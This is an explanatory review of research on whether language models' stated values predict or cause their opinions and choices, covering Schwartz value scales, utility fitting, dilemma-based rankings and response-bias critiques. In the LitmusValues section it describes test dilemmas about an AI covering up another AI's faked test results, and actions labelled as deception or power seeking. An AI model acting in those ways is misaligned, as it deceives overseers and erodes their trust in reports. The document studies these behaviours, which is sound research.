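# Do the Values Language Models Express Influence Their Opinions and Behaviour?

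## What it would mean for a model's values to influence its opinions and behaviour

A large language model is a program that a company trains on a great deal of text, first to continue it and then to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks with software tools. Such a model will answer questions about what matters in life, such as whether honesty matters more than loyalty or how important nature is, and its answers are often consistent enough to resemble those of a person with settled views. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore begun to give models the questionnaires they normally give to people, and to publish the resulting value profiles. Researchers disagree about whether these profiles predict what a model will do.

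The disagreement matters in practice because putting a few dozen questions to a model costs almost nothing, while watching it place thousands of orders or give months of medical advice is slow and expensive. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) name clinical decisions, financial advice and tutoring as areas where a cheap forecast of a model's behaviour would be useful, provided the model's answers do predict it. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a measure forecasts a separately measured outcome. A hospital that picks a model because its answers sound caring is assuming those answers have predictive validity, whether or not anyone there has checked.

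### Values, opinions and behaviour

Suppose a model rates protecting nature as very important. Someone then asks it whether the government should introduce a carbon tax, and it gives its opinion. Later, a company uses the same model as a purchasing agent that can see quotes and place orders, and the model has to choose between a cheap supplier and a more expensive one that pollutes less.

An expressed value is what a model says is important, or ranks higher, when asked, for example in a rating. An opinion is its stance on one particular question, such as whether to support a tax. Behaviour is whatever the model does in a task that does not ask about its values, including the advice it gives, what it refuses and how well it works. These terms can be used without deciding whether the model cares about anything. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, use "values" and "actions"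 only as names for things they measure, which is enough to make the question testable.

The distinction between values and opinions comes from research on people. Much of the work on models uses the theory of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Attitudes and opinions are about particular things. For example, the importance a person places on protecting nature applies at work, on holiday and when voting, whereas their opinion of a carbon tax is about one policy.

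Nearly every choice involves several values at once. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and novelty. The trade-off between these values guides the act, and each value counts according to how relevant it is to the act and how important it is to the person. In the purchasing agent's case, ordering from the clean supplier serves nature. Ordering from the cheaper one serves the client's finances, and if the client has asked for low costs, it is also a way of following the rules and being helpful. A model that rates nature highly but orders from the cheaper supplier has therefore not necessarily contradicted itself. To tell whether it has, we would need to know how it ranks nature relative to those other values. That pattern of priorities is its value orientation, and we can learn little about it from a single high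 rating.

Inferring values from opinions is no safer. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" because different values can lead to the same opinion. A person who names free speech as the country's top goal may be a tolerant liberal or a member of an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Likewise, a model could support a carbon tax because many economists do, rather than because it values nature. Testing whether valuing nature leads to supporting the tax therefore requires measuring the two separately.

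### How researchers elicit values

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives ten basic values from three kinds of need that all people share: physical needs, the need to deal with others, and the need to keep a group alive.

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |
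| | Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up religious and family customs |
| | Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break rules |
| | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
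| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue in the same act, while opposite values, such as power and universalism, conflict. The theory therefore predicts how all the values should relate to a given behaviour. The link should be strongest for one value and weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. Among people, religiosity is most closely associated with tradition and least with hedonism. If a model's clean purchasing really tracked universalism, its power score should be among the worst predictors of that purchasing, or be negatively correlated with it.

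The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. The German social-science institute GESIS documents the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey. One description includes the sentence "Looking after the environment is important to him/her." Respondents pick one of six answers, ranging from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

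To score the questionnaire, the researcher reverses the numbers so that 6 means most similar, averages the two or three items for each value, and then, to compare priorities, subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 items. Suppose a model scores 6 on nature, 5 on equal treatment and 4 on listening to people who are different, which are the three universalism items. Its raw universalism score is 5, and if its average over all 21 items is 4.2, its adjusted score is +0.8. A respondent who scores 6 on every item gets zero on every value. The subtraction also removes some response bias, the habit of answering toward one end of a scale whatever the item says.

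The short 21-item version is imprecise for the supplier example because nature makes up only a third of universalism. A newer 57-item version divides the circle into 19 values, one of which is protecting nature. Its items are also more consistent with one another. According to Schwartz, the average reliability of the ten value scores is .77, compared with .57 for the short version.

All these items leave out context on purpose. Schwartz points to an older survey scale that sorted people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When researchers replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. The answers therefore partly reflected current economic conditions. But an item with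 no context is also only distantly related to any particular purchase, which matters a good deal for forecasting behaviour.

Besides questionnaires, researchers use methods such as pairwise comparison, a forced choice in which the model must pick one of two things, perhaps a cleaner river or fifty new jobs, and cannot abstain or say that it depends. After a few hundred pairs, the researcher fits a score to each item so that the gap between two scores gives the odds of the model picking one over the other. Comparing pairs makes the model trade things off, which a rating scale lets it avoid.

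Dilemmas and concrete situations come closer to testing behaviour. Shen and colleagues combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and work, to get 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, they produced one action that fits the value and one that goes against it. A model rated its agreement with the value in that setting and, in a separate run, chose between the two actions. The rating is a stated preference, the choice is a revealed preference, and a mismatch between them is a value-action gap. Choosing between described actions is still answering a question, though, because the model doesn't carry out the action it chooses.

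The last method uses ordinary conversations instead of questions. Researchers label the values that the model's replies appeal to, such as thrift or fairness. This method comes closest to normal use, but users choose the topics, so a model that mostly helps people with spreadsheets will show very little concern for nature whether or not it values nature. The labels also depend on who assigns them.

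### Four claims that people run together

"The model's values influence what it does" can mean at least four things.

1. The value answers are consistent. The model rates nature about as highly when the wording changes, and its ratings of related values fit together.
2. The value answers predict other answers. Someone who knows the nature rating can guess the model's view of the carbon tax, or its choice of supplier, better than someone who doesn't.
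3. The values cause the opinions and choices. Raise the importance the model gives to nature, leave everything else alone, and it orders from the clean supplier more often.
4. The link is reliable across settings. It holds with another client, with more money at stake, and in a conversation where nobody has mentioned the environment.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. For example, a model could rate nature a 6 every time and still always buy from the cheap supplier. Its ratings would be perfectly consistent, but the value they express would have no influence on what it buys.

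The values a model expresses can also predict its opinions and behaviour without causing them. Many people who write warmly about nature also write in favour of carbon taxes, and a model trained on their writing could learn both habits without either depending on the other. Kocielnik and colleagues call this common-cause coupling. They separate it from priming, in which earlier text in the same conversation affects the model's response. The model's questionnaire answers are still in the conversation when it gets the task, and it continues in the same vein. A link that rests on priming disappears when the questionnaire is removed. A cause may also work only within limits. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells the agent to prize nature might lead it to choose the clean supplier when the quotes are a few dollars apart, but make no difference when that supplier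 costs a third more.

How much of this matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing a model to handle its purchasing needs only prediction. If models that express environmental values also buy greener products, the company doesn't need to know why. A developer who trains a model on documents about good values is counting on those values to cause its behaviour. An auditor who vouches for how a model will behave when nobody is watching needs the link between values and behaviour to be reliable, which is the hardest of the four to show.

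### Correlation, and what to compare with what

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At +1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, then out of 100 cases that are above average on one measure, about 50 will also be above average on the other when the correlation is 0, about 56 when it is .20, and about 66 when it is .47.

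A correlation can't be computed without variation, so if a model rates nature at 6 on every run, that rating can't be correlated with what the model buys. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models 300 times under each of several prompts, and with plain instructions the answers barely varied from run to run. Researchers therefore have to find another source of variation, and their choice of source affects which question the correlation answers.

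Researchers can compare models with one another to see whether those that rate nature higher also buy from the clean supplier more often. A company choosing among ten models wants to know this.

Researchers can also study a single model and test whether its choices across many tasks follow the order in which it ranks values, such as nature above wealth and wealth above tradition. High agreement may not be evidence of anything particular to that model, because if a model gives widely approved ratings and takes widely approved actions, the two will agree rather well. Rozen and colleagues found that, under many of their prompts, the models' ranking of values correlated above .8 with the typical human ranking, with kindness near the top and domination near the bottom. Agreement can also vary with the setting. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored .67 for scenarios set in the United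 States and .47 for the Philippines, where a score of 1 means that ratings and choices always agree.

Researchers can also vary the prompt, or the persona the model is told to play, within a single model. They can then check whether a prompt that raises the model's rating of nature also leads it to make more clean purchases. Rozen and colleagues tested only the questionnaire answers. When they told models to answer as a person who holds a given value dear, the ratings of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle rose too, while those of distant values fell, much as in people. This is good evidence of consistency under such a prompt. Under plain instructions, however, an early version of GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first and care for people close to oneself eighteenth, while people rank them sixteenth and first. The study didn't measure behaviour, so it doesn't show whether purchases would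 change with the ratings.

Comparisons within a model and between models can point in opposite directions. In an invented example, model A rates nature at 4 and makes clean purchases 60% of the time, and a greener system prompt raises these figures to 5 and 80%. The same prompt raises model B's figures from 5 and 20% to 6 and 40%. Within each model, a higher rating goes with more clean purchases, but a company that chose B over A for its higher rating would get fewer. The relationship between self-report and behaviour also varies among real models, so an average across them can misdescribe individual models. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each of 11 models under about 54 combinations of prompt and sampling settings, with the questions and the task in one conversation. The correlation between self-report and behaviour was +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

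### How well values predict behaviour in people

A model's answers may seem to predict its behaviour poorly only because observers overestimate how well people's answers predict theirs. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, expecting hotels and restaurants to turn them away. Only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to the same places asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% of the 128 that replied said no.

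LaPiere's study, published in 1934, became the standard illustration of people saying one thing and doing another, but it has flaws. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that, as one critic pointed out, the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple. They also note that the letter asked what the establishment would do, so it measured intention more than attitude. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that later readers misread the study, and that LaPiere found a gap between people's real tendency to act and what a questionnaire picks up. That reading also fits language models well, since their answers to a questionnaire may not reflect how they tend to act.

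More systematic studies also found little connection between attitudes and behaviour. A 1937 study measured students' attitudes to cheating, then let them mark their own tests, and found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and their cheating. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed this literature and concluded that correlations between attitudes and acts were "rarely above .30", and often near zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do. Some people now have much the same doubt about the values of language models.

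Psychologists largely settled on the explanation that the studies had matched broad attitudes with narrow acts. Someone who thinks well of the church may organise the picnic instead of giving money, and a researcher who counts only donations will miss that. Ajzen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which general attitudes correlated .13 with single acts, while attitudes toward those specific acts correlated .54 with them. Combining several acts also strengthens the correlation. In one study of students facing a new compulsory exam, their attitude to the exam correlated between .34 and .43 with each of three acts of protest and .60 with the three combined. A nature rating should therefore predict a year of orders better than a single day's.

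Kocielnik and colleagues judge models against two human benchmarks. They put the correlation with behaviour at roughly .20 at most for broad personality traits, and at about .47 for intentions to do a specific thing. The second figure comes from research on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which treats intention as the last step before action. The .20 limit is on the low side. The psychologist Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book is one of their sources for it, wrote of correlations between .20 and .30, and later estimates raised the limit to .40. Whichever limit is used, "Is nature important to you?" is a question about a broad value, while "Do you intend to choose the lower-emission bidder in this tender?" is about a specific action. A correlation of .2 between a model's answers to the first question and its purchases would be ordinary by human standards.

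In people, the link between values and behaviour is stronger for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them, universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz attribute the weaker links to social pressure, because when nearly everyone has to behave in a certain way, the behaviour no longer shows who holds the value. If the same is true of models, benevolence should be an especially poor value to test, because developers train nearly all models to be helpful. Nature, which falls under universalism, is more promising. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) adds that the link is stronger among people who consider the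 value more important, although the behaviour in that study was self-reported too.

Correlations like these do not establish causation, but there is also experimental evidence from humans. Ajzen and colleagues report a pooled analysis of 47 experiments that succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

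## The view that models have values which guide their choices

The simplest explanation of a model's answers about its values is that they are accurate. On this view, the model ranks some things above others, and this ranking guides its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Utility Engineering*. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They ask whether models are "merely parroting opinions" or have value systems that shape their decisions, and conclude that such systems have already emerged.

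Mazeika and colleagues argue that if a model's choices are consistent across hundreds of unrelated outcomes, the model seems to be placing those outcomes on one scale, which they call a value system. If it were only parroting remarks about carbon taxes and kayaks from different parts of the internet, nothing would make its choice between a carbon tax and a kayak consistent with its choices between each of those and five hundred dollars. They also worry that training only a model's outward behaviour may leave the scale unchanged, and that a more autonomous model has more chances to act on it.

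### From pairs of outcomes to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In one, the reader receives a kayak. In others, the United States adopts a carbon tax, global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". According to the later conference version, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and calculated the percentage of answers that favoured each outcome. They asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring pairs where the model's preference looked close and outcomes that had not come up much.

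They then fit a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome gets a bell curve of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of one fixed utility. Answering a question is like drawing one number from each of the two curves and picking the outcome with the higher number. The probability that outcome x beats outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it.

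The calculation is easier to follow with every σ set to 1, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does in a more recent use of the method. Suppose the mean utilities are 1.5 for the fall in poverty, 0.5 for the carbon tax and −0.5 for the kayak. The formula then gives the model a Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71), or 76%, chance of choosing the fall in poverty over the tax. The chance of choosing the tax over the kayak is also 76%, because the difference in mean utility is the same. For the fall in poverty over the kayak, the chance is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or 92%. A researcher who has seen a model choose poverty reduction over the tax 15 times out of 20, and the tax over the kayak 15 times out of 20, can therefore predict that it will choose poverty reduction over the kayak about 18 times out of 20, even if nobody has asked it to compare those two.

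Predictions of this kind are the main test. The researchers hold back some pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and count how often the fitted utilities predict which outcome in each held-out pair the model chose more often. If the model chose poverty reduction 11 times out of 20, a prediction of poverty reduction counts as correct. Mazeika and colleagues report a held-out accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random.

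They also find that coherence grows with scale, measured here more by exam performance than by size. Across their 23 models, held-out accuracy correlates .76 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Cycles, such as choosing poverty reduction over the tax, the tax over the kayak, and the kayak over poverty reduction, also become rare. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produce one in fewer than 1%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

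Models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome is listed first, which is awkward for this view. GPT-4o does this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, which is convincing at least for this example. In both orders, GPT-4o takes $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so the bias appears only at an amount in between. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into 50–50, and the utilities then fit the other choices much better.

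### Tests that go beyond ranking

The next tests check whether the models' utilities work like a decision-maker's, which a consistent ranking alone does not show. One test uses lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. A model that maximises expected utility should value this lottery at the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The gap between that average and the value the model gives the lottery shrinks as models become more capable, and its size correlates at −.87 with MMLU score.

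Another test checks whether models value some things as means to an end. It uses 20 small scenarios in which each starting state leads to a better or a worse end state with some probability. In one, for example, hard work makes a promotion more likely. The utilities of more capable models fit these scenarios well, but they fit poorly when the probabilities are unrealistic, so that hard work makes a promotion less likely. This may mean that models value hard work for what it leads to, but a model that simply rated both hard work and promotion as good would produce a similar pattern.

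Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict the utility of an outcome while the model processed that outcome alone. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to a network's internal activations. The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the largest it was nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. Large models therefore carry information about how they will rank an outcome before they are given the alternative, though probing doesn't show whether they use that information to choose.

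In the test closest to behaviour, the researchers ask open-ended questions instead of offering two options. For example, they ask which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and check whether it names the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models do so more than 60% of the time. If there are more than a few paintings to choose from, that is well above chance, so answers in one format predict answers in the other. But a model could name the most famous painting in both formats without its utilities causing either answer.

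Changing a model's utilities would better test whether they cause its choices. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open answers that named the highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They take this to mean that the model still uses its utilities after training, but even before training, only about a third of this small model's open answers matched its utilities.

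Their result on human lives best shows why they think the method is needed. They offered GPT-4o outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, fitted a utility curve, U = a ln(N) + b, for each country, and worked out which numbers of people had equal utility. By that calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly, so if these utilities do guide its decisions, a questionnaire would miss this. However, the ranking may not be a fixed property of the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries shift with the deployment context.

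### When value answers fit together as people's do

A model's choices can be coherent even if its values don't resemble people's. Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model's values correlate with one another in the pattern that Schwartz's circle describes for people. For each model and prompt, they computed the correlations among 19 values over 300 runs. They then mapped the values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together, rotated the map to match one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A total of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

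| Model | Plain instructions | Given a name | Given one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

These figures are for runs with sampling randomness set to zero. "Given a name" means the model answered as a person with a particular title and surname, such as a Ms. with a given surname. "Given one value" means it answered as a person who cares about one thing, such as obeying all rules and laws, described in wording from a different questionnaire. The second kind of prompt, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, produces correlations very close to human ones.

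Anchoring works because raising the anchored value also raises its neighbours. When the anchor changes from run to run, neighbouring values therefore rise and fall together, which produces the circle. A model that is told one value thus fills in the other eighteen much as a person would. This gives some support to the view that models have value systems, because in a system a change in one priority would change the others.

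However, a model told to hold any one value will also express the others that go with it. Rozen and colleagues themselves suspect that the answers to plain instructions reflect "training data artifacts rather than coherent value systems". Mazeika and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix. They told Llama 3.3 70B to choose as various American politicians would, and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at .13. This does not show that Llama holds the values of any of these politicians. A defender of the view can say that the relevant ranking is the one the model uses when nobody assigns it a character, since that is how most people meet it. That seems reasonable to me as a definition, but it attributes the values to a default character, which a system prompt can replace.

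Mazeika and colleagues find coherence under plain instructions and Rozen and colleagues do not, but the two results are compatible. Answers that barely vary from run to run can form a consistent ranking without producing the correlations needed to arrange the values in a circle.

### Values inferred from choices in dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, want to use models' values as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. They compare this to the way strongly held values sometimes precede violent acts in people. Their method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values, including truthfulness, care, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. The rankings are based on a model's choices in AIRiskDilemmas, 3,000 dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. In one, an AI finds that another AI has been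 faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model under test must answer "Action 1" or "Action 2".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled each action with the values that support it. Honest reporting might be labelled with truthfulness, and covering up with care and protection. If the model chooses to report honestly, truthfulness wins a match against the other two. After thousands of matches, each value has an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices gave privacy 1137 points and creativity 912, so on the usual chess scale privacy should win nearly four times in five. To check the value labels, the researchers had people review 150 of the dilemmas. The average rating was 4.25, where 5 means that a value strongly supports the action.

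Most leading models rank privacy first or second, but they differ on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 rank care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI is told to grade only the technique of a student's essay, but the essay contains a coded cry for help about trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek alert a human, and the other two do not.

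Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values matters more. The models' stated rankings bore little resemblance to the rankings revealed by their choices, with correlations of −.12 and −.32. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first when choosing. The revealed rankings were more consistent across contexts than the stated ones were across wordings. These results support the claim that models have stable priorities, but they also mean that asking about values in the abstract is a poor way to find them.

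### What the relative risks measure

To relate values to risky behaviour, Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each action with any such behaviour it involves, such as deception or power seeking. They then computed relative risks. A relative risk is the share of actions with a given value label that involve a behaviour, divided by the share of actions without that label that involve it. An invented set of 1,000 actions illustrates the calculation.

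| | Power seeking | No power seeking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness label | 22 | 478 | 4.4% |
| No truthfulness label | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Chiu and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.22 for truthfulness and power seeking, which is 4.4% divided by 20%. They report 2.89 for creativity and power seeking, so actions labelled creative were almost three times as likely to involve power seeking, and 1.69 for care and deception. They describe truthfulness as protective, and values such as creativity and care as raising the risk.

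However, the relative risks mostly describe the dilemmas and their labels, because both labels belong to the action and one labeller assigned both. A model that settled every dilemma by tossing a coin would choose about half the actions in each cell of the table, leaving 11 and 239 in the top row and 50 and 200 in the bottom one. The relative risk would still be 0.22, although this model would have no values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unlikely to label the same action both truthful and deceptive, whichever model chooses it. The figure for care probably has a similar origin. Claude was told to write dilemmas with no clear answer, so a lie needed a good motive, and helping someone vulnerable is an obvious one. To learn something about a model, we would have to compare its relative risk with the coin-tosser's.

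Chiu and colleagues make a better argument using an outside benchmark, HarmBench, which measures whether models resist requests for help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. None of these topics appear in the dilemmas. For 28 models with published HarmBench scores, they correlated each value's Elo rating with the model's score (higher is safer). Models that ranked privacy (.51), truthfulness (.43) and respect (.40) higher tended to be safer, while those that ranked sustainability (−.55), learning (−.49) and care (−.48) higher tended to be less safe. The coin-toss objection fails here because the values and the behaviour come from separate tests. This is predictive validity in the proper sense, and correlations of this size would be respectable in research on people.

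These results are not conclusive. The other ten values showed no significant correlation, including creativity, which had the highest relative risk for power seeking but a correlation of only −.11. With 16 values tested, about one should look significant by chance, so six is more than chance would normally produce. But many of the 28 models are related models from the same few companies, so they are not 28 independent cases. There are also exceptions, such as the small Qwen2.5 7B, which had a higher privacy rating than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1148 against 1137) but scored 67.7 on HarmBench against Claude's 98.1. The link may also have a common cause, if companies that train hard for safety teach their models both to protect privacy and to refuse dangerous requests.

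### Whether coherent choices reveal a goal

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function can be fitted to any fixed set of consistent choices, and that the fit alone is little evidence of how the chooser will treat new cases. A short program could choose between the 500 outcomes by counting the pleasant words in each, with a fixed rule for ties. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function fitted to some of them would predict the rest almost perfectly, yet the program would have no goals. Coherence is useful for ruling out random answering, but it does not show that the chooser has goals.

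Ajayi and colleagues therefore tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. In an invented example, the versions could range from a river becoming slightly less polluted to it becoming clean enough to drink. A model that prefers the slightly cleaner river to fifty new jobs should also prefer the drinkable one to those jobs.

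When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared the versions with unrelated outcomes, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose without a reversal. In the GPT-5.4 family, the full model scored lower than the smaller Mini (41.3% against 54.1%) with reasoning off. Reasoning first raised those models' scores by 17 to 33 points, but it lowered the score for GLM-4.5.

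The test is strict in that a drop from ten wins out of 20 to nine counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it picks the unrelated outcome every time, because its sequence never falls. The versions also carried information about the choices, since they helped to predict held-out answers much better than shuffled versions did. The result is compatible with the 92% for GPT-4o, because an asteroid strike and a kayak are far apart on almost any scale, while neighbouring versions of one river are close enough for small inconsistencies to show. The order is nearly perfect when the steps are simple numbers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average correlation of .9998 between how many members of a group an outcome saves and its fitted utility. Models seem to have a rough general ranking that is reliable for large differences and for counting, but much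 less so for finer distinctions of quality.

Having a goal requires more than ranking outcomes, even in detail. Someone whose goal is a clean river will give something up for it and try another way when the first one fails, without being asked to compare rivers with jobs. Nearly all the evidence in this section consists of models' answers to questions about described outcomes, and a model could give the same answers because it has learned what a helpful assistant would be expected to say.

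The view predicts behaviour that would be hard to explain if the measured values were products of the questionnaire. Utilities fitted to a purchasing agent's A-or-B answers should predict which supplier it uses months later, in a conversation with no questions about values. Raising its utility for clean rivers should change its orders as well as its answers, including in tasks unlike those used to raise it. It should also accept a higher price, or work harder, for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* casts doubt on this last prediction, as it found a gap between models' fitted utilities for outcomes and their behaviour when those outcomes served as incentives.

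## The view that the measured values are products of the questionnaire

A questionnaire can give a stable score without measuring any priority. A model that tends to pick high numbers will rate nature highly on every run, but it will also rate wealth, obedience and adventure highly. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) calls regularities like this "measurement phantoms" when researchers mistake them for psychological facts. Lin adopts a strict definition of validity, which requires that the respondent have the attribute and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Consistent answers alone don't show that either condition is met.

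Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, make the strongest case that published profiles of models fail this standard. They gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of five personality traits and 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, 29 instruments in all. For comparison, they used answers from 20,993 people who took the personality inventory and 1,507 who took the risk scales and tasks.

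### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Their method needs both forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to something other than the content.

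Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both the same way. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

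mean forward answer = θ + b

mean reverse answer = 2m − θ + b

Half the difference between these means, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias.

Suppose a five-point scale measures concern for nature with the items "Protecting rivers matters to me" and "I don't care what happens to rivers". Respondent A answers 4 to both. Respondent B answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

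| | Forward item | Reverse item | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Respondent B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

B cares about rivers, while A has no measurable view on them and tends to agree with statements. A questionnaire with only the first item would give both a 4, however many times a researcher repeated it.

The equations also show what makes a whole group of respondents differ from one another. Take three respondents with no bias and traits of 2, 3 and 4. Their forward answers are 2, 3 and 4 and their reverse answers are 4, 3 and 2, so one set falls as the other rises. Now take three with the same trait, 3, and biases of −1, 0 and +1. Both sets of answers are 2, 3 and 4, and they rise together. In general, the covariance of the two means is

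Cov(forward, reverse) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

so the correlation across respondents is negative when they differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, the correlation ρ also gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2.

### What the balanced inventory showed

For every trait, the correlation was clearly negative in people and clearly positive in models.

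| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models showed only bias, giving the same number to every item, but the correlations still range from +.55 to +.74 without them. Models also sometimes misread words like "not", but this doesn't explain the result, because the correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation.

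*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found signs of this. It measured an "agree bias", equal to twice the b in the equation above. On a five-point scale, the bias was close to zero for people on average, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. A general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the newer results, however, because some of the 56 models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end.

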